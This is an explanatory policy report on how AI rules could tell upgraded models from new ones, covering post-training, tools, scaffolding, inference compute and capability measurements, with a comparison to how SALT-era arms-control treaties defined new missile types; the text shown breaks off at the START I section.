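# When does an upgraded AI system count as a new one?

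## What can change in an AI system without training a new model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Some laws already place special duties on companies that develop these models. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues recount in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The measures under discussion include pauses, licenses and waiting periods.

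Many AI rules apply to new models, but existing systems also improve before the next model is trained. Developers train existing models further, connect them to other programs and let them use more computing power on each task. An upgrade is any change that makes an existing system more capable without a new pretraining run. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. People who write rules for new models therefore have to specify which upgrades, if any, the rules cover.

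### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture that determines how the computer combines them to turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set the weights. In pretraining, the model makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base model. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can later resume from any of them.

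The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, 100,000 of these chips would take half a year to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

FLOP measure how much computation goes into training. To measure the result, developers use pretraining loss, which indicates how badly a base model predicts data it has not seen, so lower is better. They often report it as perplexity, a related measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI recently published such figures for 13 of its models, all tested on one fixed set of data from its own code.

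Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In fine-tuning, someone trains the existing model on a smaller set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to good results. People may judge the results, or software may check them automatically, for instance by running a program the model wrote.

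A new product name need not mean a new pretraining run. OpenAI made o1, o3 and GPT-5 by applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing pretrained models, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Post-training used to take little compute compared with pretraining. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning took around 1% of pretraining compute, and the largest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Developers have since used far more compute for post-training.

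The coding company Cursor built its model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. As Rush describes in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor continued the base model's pretraining on data heavy in code and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. A Cursor employee said that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Continued pretraining is hard to classify as either making a new model or upgrading an old one. It starts from finished weights, as fine-tuning does, but it extends the original pretraining and can be just as large.

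Whether an improvement shows up also depends on the measure. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining can lower the loss, but no amount of reinforcement learning changes the loss of the original base model. Measuring gains from reinforcement learning requires testing the finished model. A capability index, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, does this by combining results on many benchmarks into a single score.

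### What surrounds a model in use

People rarely use a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Engineers can make such a system more capable without changing the models' weights. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists reasoning loops, document retrieval and tool use as ways to do this.

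Tool access lets a model use a browser, a code interpreter, databases or other programs. With a code interpreter, a model can write and run a short program to do a long calculation instead of guessing the answer. Scaffolding is software around the model that plans its steps, stores notes, runs several copies or checks answers. An AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, is typically a model with both tools and scaffolding.

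Inference compute is the computing power a model uses to answer, rather than the computing power used to train it. The same weights can produce an answer immediately or first write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning. Writing out the reasoning takes longer but often gives better results in mathematics, coding and science. It works best when post-training has taught the model to do it, so a gain from more inference compute may depend on earlier training.

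According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability improvements after January 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used, and less from model size alone. Progress in pretraining has since sped up again. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A rule written in 2026 therefore has to account for improvements made both during pretraining and after it.

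An ability can also move between software and a model's weights. Developers now train models inside agent software and reward them for planning, carrying out and debugging work over many turns. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesizes that this training replaces scaffolding models would otherwise need, such as software for searching over what to try next or recovering from a failed step. In its experiments, adding hand-designed structure to a plain coding agent brought poor and often negative returns. If the hypothesis holds, engineers may add an ability through software in one release and through training in the next.

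### Which changes alter the weights, and who can make them

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) sorts changes by whether they affect the model or only the rest of the system. The model is the trained parameters and their architecture. The system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts. Without changing the model, developers can change its standing instructions, a database it consults or the setting that controls how varied its answers are. Fine-tuning does change the model, even if the original weights stay frozen and the new training goes into a small add-on called an adapter, because the adapter also consists of trained parameters. Whether a filter that blocks harmful requests counts as a model depends on whether its makers trained it or wrote it as a list of rules.

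A regulator can use this to identify what has changed, but not to decide whether the change is large enough to make a new model, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. New instructions can transform a system's behavior without changing the model. A short fine-tuning run can alter the weights with almost no effect that a user would notice.

The developer can make every kind of change. Customers who use the model through the developer's servers can connect tools, build scaffolding and pay for more inference compute. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, where the customer supplies the examples but never receives the weights. Customers may also collect a model's answers and train a different model on them, which is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that in some cases as few as 1,000 such answers were enough to fine-tune a highly capable model.

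Anyone who has a model's published weights can change the model in any way its original developer can, within the limits of their money and chips. Cursor did this with Kimi K2.5. The original developer cannot recall the weights after publishing them, so a rule that binds only that developer will not cover these upgrades.

### Four kinds of rule

A rule needs a trigger, meaning the event or measurement that brings a system under it. The same upgrade can set off one trigger but not another.

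**A ban on new training runs** takes effect earliest, before the model exists. It has to define a run, including whether resuming from an old checkpoint starts a new one. The simplest option in the proposal by Lifland and colleagues is broader than such a ban. It would temporarily pause all improvements to frontier capabilities, including those of models that companies use only internally.

**A license before release** allows training but requires approval before the model reaches customers. The difficulty is deciding how much change the approval covers. The EU's AI Act treats high-risk systems, such as certain medical or hiring tools, similarly. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), these systems need a conformity assessment before they go on the market, and the law treats a substantially modified system as a new one that needs another assessment. An approval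 can also cover upgrades in advance. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, can authorize a plan for future changes together with the device. Retraining that follows the plan and meets its acceptance criteria then needs no new submission, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026).

**A duty to test and report** applies under the AI Act to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. They must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These requirements do not in themselves stop a model from being developed or released. After an upgrade, the earlier test results may no longer describe the system in use.

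**A waiting period before use** lets a developer finish a model but delays some of its applications. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies might use a model for AI research and development only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Such a rule depends on when training counts as finished. A model under regular maintenance may never become eligible if every fine-tuning run restarts the wait, but if no run does, a company could wait nine months and then add a large round of reinforcement learning the day before use.

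### How a line can fail

Rules that treat new models differently from upgraded ones can miss large gains in capability. Sometimes the trigger measures the wrong thing. For example, a limit based on pretraining loss can miss gains that a developer makes through reinforcement learning. Companies can also choose their methods so that a change counts as an upgrade. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a business that adapts a high-risk system through text prompts rather than fine-tuning. The effect may be the same, but the business can more easily argue that it has not substantially modified the system.

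Small upgrades can also add up to a large gain without exceeding a rule's limit, depending on the baseline, the earlier version against which the rule measures a change. Suppose a rule permits a gain of up to 5 points on a capability index, and a developer releases three successive upgrades worth 4 points each. Under a moving baseline, each upgrade is compared with the last approved version, so all three pass and the system ends up 12 points better. Under a fixed baseline, the second upgrade exceeds the limit because it brings the total gain to 8 points.

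The opposite mistake is to treat every patch as a new model. Developers correct faults and update models all the time, often through fine-tuning. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on the use of AI by government agencies, warns that requiring the full process for every minor adjustment "would freeze AI deployment". Heim and Koessler objected to counting fine-tuning compute for a similar reason. Many companies fine-tune the same base model, often repeatedly, and measuring each version again would burden all of them. They proposed counting only pretraining compute, and repeating capability tests periodically and whenever enhanced versions form a new model family. The case for leaving out post-training was stronger when it added about 1% to total training compute.

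Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They have in mind a limit on the computing power companies devote to improving AI, where counting harmless work uses up part of a company's allowance. Under a license, the same mistake could delay a repair to a model already in wide use, so the preference is harder to defend there unless urgent repairs get a faster route to approval.

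### One developer and eight possible changes

A hypothetical developer has one approved model, which it pretrained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is a large run even for 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each. The developer is considering eight changes.

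| Change | Alters the weights? | Added training compute | Who else could make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety patch: brief fine-tuning to refuse a newly discovered kind of harmful request | Yes | Negligible | Customers with fine-tuning access; holders of published weights |
| Browser and code tools | No | None | Customers |
| Scaffolding that runs 100 copies | No | None | Customers |
| 100 times more inference compute per task | No | None | Customers, within the developer's limits |
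| Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute | Yes | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Holders of published weights |
| Reinforcement learning with 30% | Yes | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Holders of published weights |
| Continued pretraining with 50% | Yes | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Holders of published weights |
| New pretraining run with the same compute but better algorithms | Creates new weights | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Any developer with the chips and the algorithms |

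Some of these are more alike than their names suggest. A hundred copies that divide up a task may use as much computing power as one copy that reasons a hundred times longer, though dividing the task requires new software and reasoning longer may need only a different setting. The safety patch could instead be a rule-based filter, which would leave the weights unchanged.

At this scale, even a small percentage of the original compute can be a large amount. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would use half of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes that a whole model poses systemic risk. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and continued pretraining would together add 81% of the original compute, although none of them alone would add more than 50%.

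The continued pretraining would bring the model's pretraining total to 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer had spent that amount in a single run, there would have been only one model to approve. The new pretraining run, by contrast, is the only one of the eight that plainly produces a new model, but pretraining compute alone doesn't distinguish that model from the approved one.

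## How much can upgrades add to a model that already exists?

The computing power used for an upgrade is a poor guide to how much it adds. WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, learned to use a web browser through fine-tuning that took about 0.01% of the model's original training compute. This improved its performance on one question-answering benchmark more than a 13 times larger original training run would have.

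Estimates like this one come from comparing a model's performance with and without a single enhancement. More recent evidence comes from comparing finished models whose base models predict text about equally well. These newer comparisons cover a wider range of tasks but make it harder to tell which change caused the gain.

### Converting an upgrade into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. They sorted the techniques into five kinds:

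- **Tools:** teaching the model to use other programs, such as a web browser.
- **Prompting:** changing the text the model receives, for instance by including a few solved examples.
- **Scaffolding:** structuring the model's reasoning, or passing work between several copies of it.
- **Solution choice:** generating many candidate answers and selecting one.
- **Data:** producing more or better examples for fine-tuning.

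These techniques help with different tasks, so their raw results are hard to compare. Five extra percentage points on a mathematics test may be a bigger improvement than five points on a test of factual knowledge, or a smaller one. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

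1. Measure the performance, p, of a model that used training compute C and has no enhancement.
2. Measure the performance, p\*, of a model that used the same training compute and has the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute, C′, that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p\*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. Toolformer then outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions involving dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much training compute as Toolformer. If Toolformer's compute is C, GPT-3 used about 20C and still fell short of p\*, so C′ must be more than about 20C and the compute-equivalent gain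 more than about 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the compute used for pretraining.

The estimated gain depends on the benchmark and the comparison model. On question answering, Toolformer beat OPT, a model trained with about 7 times as much compute, so that comparison supports only a gain of more than 7. The method also assumes that developers use training compute as efficiently as possible. If a better-planned training run could have matched GPT-3 with less compute, the gain on the first set of benchmarks might be below 20.

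Most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated were above 5, and some were above 20. The table gives a selection.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference compute, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use five tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
| WebGPT: fine-tuning to use a browser | More than 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | Same |
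| Asking the model to think step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS: scaffolding for an agent | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical text | About 5 in science and engineering, more than 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Same |
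| InstructGPT: fine-tuning to follow instructions | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31% | Same |

Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4. One percent of that is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000, excluding staff costs. Far more organizations can afford these amounts than can afford to pretrain a frontier model.

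The hypothetical developer from earlier pretrained its model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If an enhancement with a gain of 5 worked equally well at that scale, the model would perform like one pretrained with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP on the tasks the enhancement helped with. Yet the fine-tuning might add no more than 1% to the developer's total compute.

The upgraded model would not necessarily match the larger one at everything. Extra pretraining tends to help with a wide variety of tasks, while learning to use a calculator mainly helps with arithmetic. The figure for InstructGPT is an extreme example because enlarging a pretraining run is a very inefficient way to teach a model to follow instructions. Even modest fine-tuning therefore has the same effect on instruction following as an enormous amount of extra pretraining.

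Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results in other papers. They did not have high confidence in any single estimate, and they left open how the gains change as models grow and how much several enhancements can add when combined. In one combination, researchers took the model they had fine-tuned on cleaned text, let it answer each question many times and submitted the most common answer. The estimated gain on two mathematics benchmarks rose to more than 2,000, but this required at least 64 times as much inference compute.

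The estimates are for models from 2023 and earlier. Developers have since made step-by-step reasoning and tool use part of ordinary post-training. A model released in 2026 usually has these abilities from the start, so adding them again would improve it much less.

### Similar base models with very different scores

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's base models and argued that developers should use loss to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, responded in December with his own company's loss curve. He also compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

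| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

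Each company measures loss on its own data, so losses can be compared between two OpenAI models but not between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic one. The base models behind GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning.

The three Claude models' scores span 10 points. The middle model scored 3 points higher than the first but kept the same official name. Anthropic released it in October 2024 as a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and "3.6" began as a nickname among users.

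Nearly equal loss does not prove that two models started from the same weights. AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that most OpenAI models are modifications of a small number of base models, including GPT-4o. But a company could also have trained a new base model of similar quality, or continued an old one's pretraining in a way that barely changed its loss on this test. The figures are best read as showing how much scores can rise when the base model's quality stays about the same.

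**How large is 22 points?** Epoch AI publishes the original index, but Anthropic's scores are on a different version of it. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, both versions use item response theory, a statistical technique that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time. A model can therefore receive a score without taking every test. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The companion notes, *Epoch AI*, say that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable because few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones.

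Scores on the public index and Anthropic's version of it do seem to be close. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the public index, and Anthropic's version also gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130. The rates of progress are similar too. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year on the public index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. Anthropic has reported a trend of about 13.6 points a year on its version for its leading models through Claude Opus 4.6.

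The difference between GPT-4o and o3 equals roughly a year and a half of frontier progress at the recent rate of 13.6 to 15 points a year. The difference between GPT-4o and o1 equals about a year, and the 10-point difference between the Claude models equals eight or nine months. These comparisons are partly circular, because o1 and o3 were frontier models and helped raise the recent rate. At the earlier rate of 8 points a year, o3's advantage over GPT-4o would equal almost three years of progress.

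**Better pretraining still helped.** GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. But it scored 12 points lower than o3, which had a higher loss. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate the minimum a model can do rather than the maximum. This is one of his objections to a limit based on loss alone.

The loss data may be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into pieces for the model to predict, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Larger pieces are harder to predict, so the losses before and after the change may not be comparable unless OpenAI corrected for it. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is unlikely but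 possible.

The tokenizer problem matters most for claims that cover a longer period, such as Mowshowitz's observation that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The problem affects the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 less, since both came after the tokenizer changed.

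### Separating reasoning, tools and scaffolding

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses more inference compute. It also learned during training when and how to use tools. When OpenAI launched o3, it credited the model's results to the combination of reasoning and full tool access.

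The causes matter to a regulator because customers can make some of these changes themselves. If most of the gain came from tools, many more people could achieve it than if it came from reinforcement learning.

The overall trend does not show how much upgrades add to an existing model. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the public capability index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete half the time. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted these three best. Reasoning models had started with a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. But within the same few months, developers had expanded reinforcement learning and inference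 compute and begun to have models write out their reasoning, so Epoch AI could not tell how much each change contributed.

**Inference compute** is the easiest of these to isolate, because a researcher can give the same weights different amounts of computing power. OpenAI published charts of o1's performance when it introduced the model in September 2024. With 100 times more inference compute, o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students, rose from roughly 20% to 80%. In the same charts, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improved accuracy about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. If that trend had continued, the same rise in accuracy would have taken around 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

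Using 100 times more inference compute per task is also one of the eight changes in the hypothetical example. On a test like AIME, it could make a large difference without any change to the weights. The effect was large for o1 partly because o1 had already learned to use long reasoning.

More computing power helps less when a problem is far beyond the model's ability. Researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley found in 2024 that extra computing power at inference could let a small model outperform one 14 times its size on problems where the small model already had some success. If a model almost never finds the right answer, a hundred attempts may include few or no correct answers to choose from.

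**Scaffolding** has produced mixed results. In the 2023 survey, the LATS agent had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 10 on a coding benchmark, compared with showing the model a few examples. But it used about 80 times as much inference compute, so part of its advantage may have come from running the model more often rather than from how the scaffolding organized the work. The 2026 experiments with a plain coding agent were less favorable to scaffolding.

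These findings are compatible because LATS turned a model that answered questions into an agent, while the later experiments tried to improve a working agent. Estimates of what scaffolding can add should therefore account for what the approved system already includes. A rule that assumed a tenfold gain from any new scaffolding would overstate the effect on a strong agent.

**Tool access** is harder to measure separately because Toolformer and WebGPT both combined tools with fine-tuning, and o3 combined them with reasoning. A tool's value also varies greatly with the task. A browser may add nothing to a task that needs no outside information, but it lets a model answer questions about events after its training data ends. No amount of extra pretraining on the old data could do that, so the compute-equivalent gain for such questions has no finite value.

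Another Epoch AI result may indicate how much models depend on these aids. The fourth measure in its study came from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems on which models had five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI found no acceleration on this measure, possibly because the recent gains are smaller when a model cannot use tools or keep trying, or because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on this sort of task. The result is tentative because Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models.

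The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. An upgrade that adds a great deal in these fields may add much less in work where answers are harder to check.

### Can an upgrade let a model skip a generation?

Heim and Koessler accepted that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They still wanted regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because they saw no evidence to support adding post-training compute to it. Scaling laws, which researchers use to predict performance from compute, describe pretraining. One FLOP of fine-tuning may have a very different effect from one FLOP of pretraining.

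A related argument is that upgrades rarely let an older model overtake a newer one. A developer that finds a better way to post-train or prompt an old model can usually apply the same method to a newer model, which may benefit even more. Davidson and colleagues found that enhancements often work only in large enough models, and that step-by-step prompting typically improves larger models the most. If so, upgrades would improve every generation without changing their order, and pretraining compute would remain a good way to identify the most capable models.

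Even the gains that Heim and Koessler accepted are large compared with the difference between one model generation and the next. They estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grew about fourfold each year. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of growth, and a 20-fold gain about 26 months. Several estimates in the 2023 survey exceeded 20-fold, but all of them applied to particular benchmarks rather than to a model's overall ability.

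The newer data include a case where an upgrade put a model ahead of one with a better base model. According to Cotra and Denain, the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.027 lower than o3's, or more than a year of pretraining progress at that pace, yet o3 outscored it by 12 points. o1 also led the public capability index for a little over three months, even though its base model was no better at predicting text than GPT-4o's. Epoch AI found that only GPT-4 has held the lead longer.

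Supporters of the argument could reply that this comparison was unfair because GPT-4.5 did not receive the same training in reasoning as o3. With that training, it might well have scored higher, and the newer generation would then rank above the older one again. This is a reasonable defense of using pretraining compute to rank models over several years, but it is less useful for a rule that has to be applied to a particular model at a particular time. For several months, the most capable model was not the one with the most pretraining compute.

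The argument is even weaker under a pause on new models, because it relies on newer base models appearing and receiving the same upgrades. It then matters how far upgrades can improve the existing models. OpenAI's models gained 22 points with little change in loss, which is more than a year of frontier progress at either the recent or the earlier rate. Anthropic's gained 10 points, which is less than a year of progress at the recent rate and somewhat more than a year at the earlier one.

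It is uncertain whether upgrades could repeat this. GPT-4o had not learned to reason at length, so it had more to gain than a model that already has. Part of the improvement that Epoch AI found came as a jump with the first reasoning models. But progress among reasoning models remained faster after the jump, so the first ones did not exhaust the gains from post-training.

The data from 2024 and 2025 may overstate the share of current progress that comes from upgrades, because progress in pretraining has recently accelerated. At the pace Cotra and Denain estimate for the period since early 2026, about 0.156 a year, covering the distance between o3 and GPT-4.5 takes about two months instead of more than a year. Better pretraining may also have contributed to the unusually large jump in capability from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human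 research and has not published the details, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers increased training compute another likely factor.

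## How did arms control treaties define a new weapon?

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with long-range nuclear missiles. From 1972 onward they agreed to limit these weapons, but both kept improving the missiles they already had. Their negotiators therefore had to decide how much an existing missile could change before it counted as a new one. They used lists of physical features and percentages, which they revised in each major treaty.

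The treaties covered intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which fly more than 5,500 kilometers from launchers on land, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Each missile carries one or more reentry vehicles, which bring the warheads back through the atmosphere to their targets. A missile's throw-weight is the useful weight it can deliver, made up of the reentry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys.

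### Why the negotiators wanted a line

A limit on the number of missiles does little if each side can replace its missiles with much better ones. A country that replaces a single-warhead missile with one that carries ten has ten times as many warheads in the same launcher. The 1979 *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) therefore set out to limit weapons "quantitatively and qualitatively" and called for restraint in developing new types.

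Missile types also made it possible to count warheads. Satellites can find a missile's launcher but can't show how many warheads the missile carries. START I, the next major treaty, assigned each type a fixed number of warheads and counted every deployed missile of that type as carrying that number. This worked only if each side could tell the other's types apart.

SALT II, START I and New START all allowed both sides modernization, the treaty term for improving or replacing an existing weapon, as long as they kept to the treaties' other limits. A ban on every change would have been hard to follow, because missiles age and a replacement part is rarely identical to the original. Each government also wanted its missiles to keep working against an opponent that was improving its own forces. A ban would have been hard to enforce too, because if one side had secretly replaced a guidance computer,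 the other would have had little chance of noticing. Its great advantage would have been that nobody had to judge how much change was too much.

### SALT I limited the silo

The first agreement, the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but did not define a new type of missile. Most ICBMs stood in silos, underground shafts that satellites can observe during construction. Since a much larger missile usually needs a larger silo, the negotiators limited silo size. Each side could modernize its silos but could not significantly increase their dimensions, which the two governments agreed meant an increase of more than 10 to 15 percent.

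This left some doubt about how much bigger a silo could become. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume depends on its depth and on the square of its diameter:

- Making it 15% deeper adds 15% to the volume.
- Making it 15% wider adds 32%, because 1.15² is about 1.32.
- Doing both adds 52%, because 1.15³ is about 1.52.

SALT II removed the doubt by limiting volume directly. Each side could increase a silo's original internal volume by up to 32% by making the silo wider, deeper or both. "Original" meant the silo's size on May 26, 1972, when the two countries signed SALT I, or on the day the silo became operational, if that was later. A country that had already enlarged an older silo by 20% could not add another 32% to the result.

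Silo size was only an indirect measure of missile size, because a designer could fit a larger missile in the same silo by using the space more efficiently.

### SALT II allowed one new missile each

SALT II defined a new missile by how the missile itself differed from existing ones. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979, and it was to last until the end of 1985. The US Senate never voted on it, so it never entered into force, but both governments said they would observe its limits.

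*SALT II* (1979) allowed each country to test and deploy one new type of light ICBM and banned all other new types of ICBM. A missile was light if neither its full weight at launch nor its throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM already deployed, the Soviet SS-19. The ban did not cover SLBMs.

The details are in the agreed statements and common understandings that the two leaders signed with the treaty, which appear in *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979). An ICBM was a new type if it differed from the ICBMs that either side had flight-tested by May 1, 1979, in any one of these respects:

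- the number of stages, which are the sections that burn and drop away in turn;
- the type of propellant in any stage, liquid or solid;
- the length, by more than 5%;
- the largest diameter, by more than 5%;
- the launch-weight, by more than 5%;
- the throw-weight, by more than 5%.

A decrease of more than 5% counted as well as an increase, since a much smaller missile could also be a new design. Under this rule alone, a country that removed warheads from a missile might have made it light enough to qualify as a new type. The negotiators therefore made an exception for missiles that became lighter because they carried fewer reentry vehicles or decoys, and the exception included any accompanying reduction in propellant.

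**Warheads had a separate limit.** Neither side could put more reentry vehicles on an existing type of ICBM than it had tested on that type by May 1, 1979. The maximum for the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, was ten. On missiles with several reentry vehicles, each one also had to weigh at least as much as the lightest already tested on that type. This made it harder to prepare a missile for extra warheads by shrinking its existing ones. The American Minuteman III had been tested with seven reentry vehicles, but the United States had deployed it with no more than three and agreed not to exceed that number.

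SALT II gave the permitted new missile its own baseline and let engineers adjust the design during development. The number of stages and the types of propellant had to stay the same from the first launch. The length, diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight could change until the 25th launch, or until the last launch before deployment if that came earlier. After that, each had to stay within 5% of the value it had reached.

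The design also had to settle before that point, with the values for each of the four features staying within 10% of one another during the last 12 of these launches. Otherwise, a country might have tested two quite different missiles under one name and chosen between them at the end. An AI license could similarly let a developer change a model freely until release, then fix the approved version as the baseline.

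### A fixed baseline stops small changes from adding up

The date in SALT II was as important as the percentage. Suppose a missile has a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms, and its owner increases this by 5% ten times in a row. Under a moving baseline, the limit applies to each increase separately, so all ten are allowed. Each one also builds on the last:

1,000 kg × 1.05¹⁰ = 1,629 kg

The missile can now deliver about 63% more than the original, although no single step exceeded 5%. Under SALT II's fixed baseline, the limit would have stayed at 1,050 kilograms. The first increase would have reached that limit, and the second, to 1,102.5 kilograms, would have made the missile a new type.

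| Number of 5% increases | Throw-weight | Total increase | Moving baseline | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050 kg | 5% | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | 1,102.5 kg | 10.25% | Allowed | New type |
| 5 | 1,276 kg | 28% | Allowed | New type |
| 10 | 1,629 kg | 63% | Allowed | New type |

A moving baseline allows even more growth when the limit is a percentage, because the permitted increase grows with the missile. The first increase adds 50 kilograms and the tenth adds about 78.

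Small changes to different features can also add up. A missile that becomes 5% longer and 5% wider has nearly 16% more volume, because 1.05³ is about 1.158. If the extra space held propellant, the launch-weight would probably rise by more than 5%. The missile would then have exceeded SALT II's limit on changes in launch-weight, even though neither dimension exceeded its own limit.

A fixed baseline becomes more burdensome over time. SALT II was meant to last six and a half years. If it had run much longer, both sides would have had to keep building close copies of 1970s missiles, apart from the one new type each was allowed.

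### START I made new types legal but hard to claim

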